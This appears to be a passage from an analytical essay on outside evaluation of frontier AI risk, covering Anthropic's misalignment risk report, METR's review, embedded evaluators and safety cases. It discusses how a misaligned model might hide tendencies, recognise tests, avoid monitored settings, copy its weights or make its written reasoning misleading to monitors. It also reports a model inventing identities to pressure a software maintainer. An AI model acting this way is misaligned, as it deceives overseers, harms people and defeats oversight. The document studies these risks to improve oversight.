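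METR stood by its conclusions. It also disclosed these terms, so readers can allow for them, mainly by treating the report as better evidence about the industry as a whole than about which company is safest.

### How Anthropic divided the risk

Anthropic's August risk report, which The Next Web dates to the 14th, contains a much more formal argument. The part on misalignment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic first argued that there was a low risk of harm through a route outside its eight pathways, and a low risk from misalignment that somebody had deliberately engineered. It thought that planting a capable hidden flaw during training would be difficult and that few people would have a motive to do it. The point about difficulty seems stronger, since a hostile government could have a motive.

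Anthropic then divided the remaining risk by whether staff already knew about the misalignment and whether it would appear across many kinds of work (pervasive) or only in particular situations (context-dependent). For example, an agent with context-dependent misalignment might handle invoices honestly for months but misbehave if it found an unguarded administrator account.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
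|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | It is very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | The expected harm is low | Likely |

For each kind of misalignment, the risk is roughly the chance that it exists, times the chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm if nothing stopped it, times the chance that the safeguards fail. Anthropic was least confident in its safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment. Its case for that kind depends mostly on the misalignment not existing.

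### Why so much depends on covert capability

Nobody can directly observe that a model has no hidden harmful tendency. Anthropic instead reasons that if a model had one, it would have seen signs of it. This argument is good only if the model is bad at hiding such signs, so Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Invented figures can illustrate how much a model's ability to hide a tendency matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before any testing, that a model has a severe and pervasive hidden tendency. If the model is bad at hiding, staff would notice signs of such a tendency 95% of the time, so finding none would reduce the chance that it exists from 5% to about 0.3%. If the model is good at hiding, staff would notice signs only 10% of the time, and finding none would reduce the chance only to about 4.5%. The second risk is about 17 times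 the first, even though staff found no signs in either case.

Anthropic gave four kinds of evidence for its view that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to be misaligned, an examination of how these particular models were trained, and its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", though together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent. But most assume that serious misbehaviour would be visible, so several would be weaker at once if a model could hide it well.

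The argument about safeguards has a similar weakness. For reversible harm, Anthropic expects a misaligned model to make many attempts, many of them in monitored settings, so staff would detect at least one and respond. As with the 20-step plan, this reasoning holds only if each attempt has its own chance of being detected. A model with strong covert capabilities would make fewer attempts and choose unmonitored settings.

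Anthropic is right to treat irreversible harm separately, because catching a model's later attempt to copy its weights does not help if an earlier one succeeded.

Anthropic listed the main ways it could be wrong, each of which would make a clean record less reassuring. Models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and might recognise tests more often. Their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

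In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi notes Anthropic's disclosure that training had put a good deal of grading pressure on models' written reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make monitors that read it less useful. METR's assessment of the four companies had relied partly on their statements that they did not intentionally train reasoning to look legible, but training can have that effect unintentionally.

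### Why the rating rose

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low" in February. In April, it kept that rating for Mythos Preview but warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August, it raised the rating to "low".

The August rating seems to reflect Anthropic's reduced confidence in some of the claims supporting a lower rating, rather than the discovery of a particular catastrophic tendency. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". But after the attack on Hugging Face, it had less confidence in the argument that severe misalignment arises only if researchers deliberately train for it. It also had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's incident, in which Mythos 5 invented identities to put pressure on a software maintainer. It is sensible to raise a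 rating when the reasons for the lower one weaken, because a developer that waited for proof of danger would usually act too late.

The labels make it hard to know how large the change was. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 could move a risk from "very low" to "low", but so could a rise from one in 1,000 to one in 900, depending on where the boundary lies. Developers would help readers by giving even a rough probability range for each label.

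### METR's review of the August rating

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

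They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because a method that returns "low" whatever the risk provides no evidence. Even if a method returned "low" nine times in ten when the risk was high, and every time when the risk was low, a "low" result should barely change anyone's mind.

The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone relying on the public version alone would therefore have underestimated how much opportunity a model had.

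The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, without the wider access that METR received later. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented, but their conclusions stayed the same.

Anthropic and its reviewers therefore reached the same rating for different reasons. Anthropic's argument drew on all three factors, so it could still hold if one of them weakened somewhat. METR relied mainly on the model's limited capability. If the next model is much better at long covert plans, Anthropic's alignment tests and monitoring, as METR assessed them, would not be enough to keep the rating at "low".

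### Giving the judgement an expiry date

An argument that models lack a capability stops holding once a model has it, so the argument's age should be counted from when the evidence was collected, which may be well before publication. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR's review of it appeared on 20 October. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grew by about 85% between those dates. The review's conclusion could be correct for July and still be a poor guide to the models in use when people read it.

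Anthropic's 2025 pilot report offered a partial solution. According to METR, which reviewed it, the report argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This saves a developer from starting again after every minor update. It works if the scope names abilities that evaluators can test, rather than leaving the developer to decide each time whether a new model feels similar.

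The wholesaler's directors would already repeat the tests whenever the agent's model or permissions changed. If they approve it until 1 June, they could also write down other events that would end the approval early:

- The agent passes a covert-capability test that the directors' reasoning assumed it would fail.
- The firm removes a check on its work.
- Someone discovers a serious incident involving the same model elsewhere.
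- A change in how the model reasons makes its written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

The condition about capability needs a margin, because a fresh assessment takes time. Suppose the directors believe a takeover would require reliable work on tasks lasting 160 hours, and a new assessment takes three months. At the recent rate of improvement, a model's horizon would grow by about 78% in that time, so they should reopen the question when the horizon reaches about 90 hours. A sudden jump in capability between models could exceed even that margin, so the agent should lose its riskier permissions during the assessment.

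### Arrangements for outside checking

Developers have several reasons to want their models to look safe, and people who work closely on an argument can easily miss its faults. Anthropic gave an internal Stress-Testing Team the unredacted version of its April report, and its August report includes a review by Claude. Either may catch mistakes, but a company's own staff aren't independent of it, and Claude is the family of models whose safety is in question.

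Reviews of a developer's written argument have already led to changes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that Anthropic produced. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and again expected Anthropic to amend the public version. But a reviewer who sees only the argument and the evidence chosen to support it may never learn about a monitoring gap that the developer left out or hadn't noticed.

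Embedded assessment is meant to address this by placing independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends that developers start immediately with three areas: monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating urgent findings. Annual reports would be far too infrequent at the current pace of AI improvement.

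Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in how evaluations go wrong and no equity in the company they assess.

Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms for publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long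 as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

Also in October, METR set out its own approach to transparency, under which it can disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Its heavily redacted November assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic was an early test of these terms. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

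OpenAI has put more emphasis on safety cases, its structured arguments for continuing a training run. A safety case can make a developer commit to particular claims before it proceeds, which an embedded evaluator can't do. However, the developer writes the case, so its value as an outside check depends on whether anyone independent can examine the evidence and test the weakest claims. METR's *Updates* records an early example of such testing, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A safety case that relied on that system would have to account for them.

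| Arrangement | Who makes the risk judgement | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, early 2026 | Outside evaluator | Non-public information, or its whole participation |
| Review of Anthropic's August rating | Anthropic, then an outside reviewer | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Outside evaluator | Material in agreed categories |
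| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI | Depends on what OpenAI agrees to share |

Of these, embedded access seems best for finding problems nobody has written down, and safety cases seem best for making a developer state what it is relying on. They would work better together. An evaluator could spend three months inside the company trying to disprove the safety case's most important claim, such as that the model cannot hide a long plan.

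Access does not guarantee a good assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed the importance of the evaluators' expertise and of tests that others can repeat. Tests are especially hard to repeat when the evidence comes from private conversations and unreleased models.

### Whether evaluators depend too much on developers

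All of this access is voluntary, and the developer can end it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR therefore can't be one, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that some of them, by METR's own account, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest if it were held to the standards of financial auditing.

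A reader commenting on METR's summary of its four-company assessment made the same point: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR admitted that working relationships affected its choices, which supports this.

The objection about staffing is partly right. If each of the six embedded evaluators read 50 transcripts a day, they would cover about 1,500 in a working week, or 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag. That is still 30 times as many as Anthropic's staff were reading. A small team can't supervise a company's daily work, but it can learn a lot by sampling and by attacking the monitoring system.

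Cotra, who works at METR, offers the best reply to the worry about bias. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice if an evaluator has been too friendly. Outsiders would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on every difficult question. She also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly, so investigators should focus on producing new evidence instead of certifying existing arguments.

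METR's record partly supports this reply. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But readers can judge only the criticisms METR published, and METR has said it sometimes held back unflattering ones.

The reply is weakest where the evidence is most sensitive. In the November assessment, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders most need to check an evaluator's judgement when the evidence is ambiguous, but they could not check METR's because that evidence was redacted.

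Gyges is also concerned that voluntary checks could replace real oversight. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about where the evaluators work but misleading about their authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't remove them. Voluntary access is still much better than none, since evaluators have already used it to find weaknesses in monitoring at two companies, but it shouldn't count as a reason to do without a regulator.

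Developers could reduce some of the dependence without new laws by granting access for a fixed term, giving several months' notice before ending it, and letting the evaluator announce any early withdrawal and the reasons for it. Ordinary companies already accept something similar. If the wholesaler's auditor resigned in Britain, it would generally have to report any circumstances that shareholders or creditors ought to know about.
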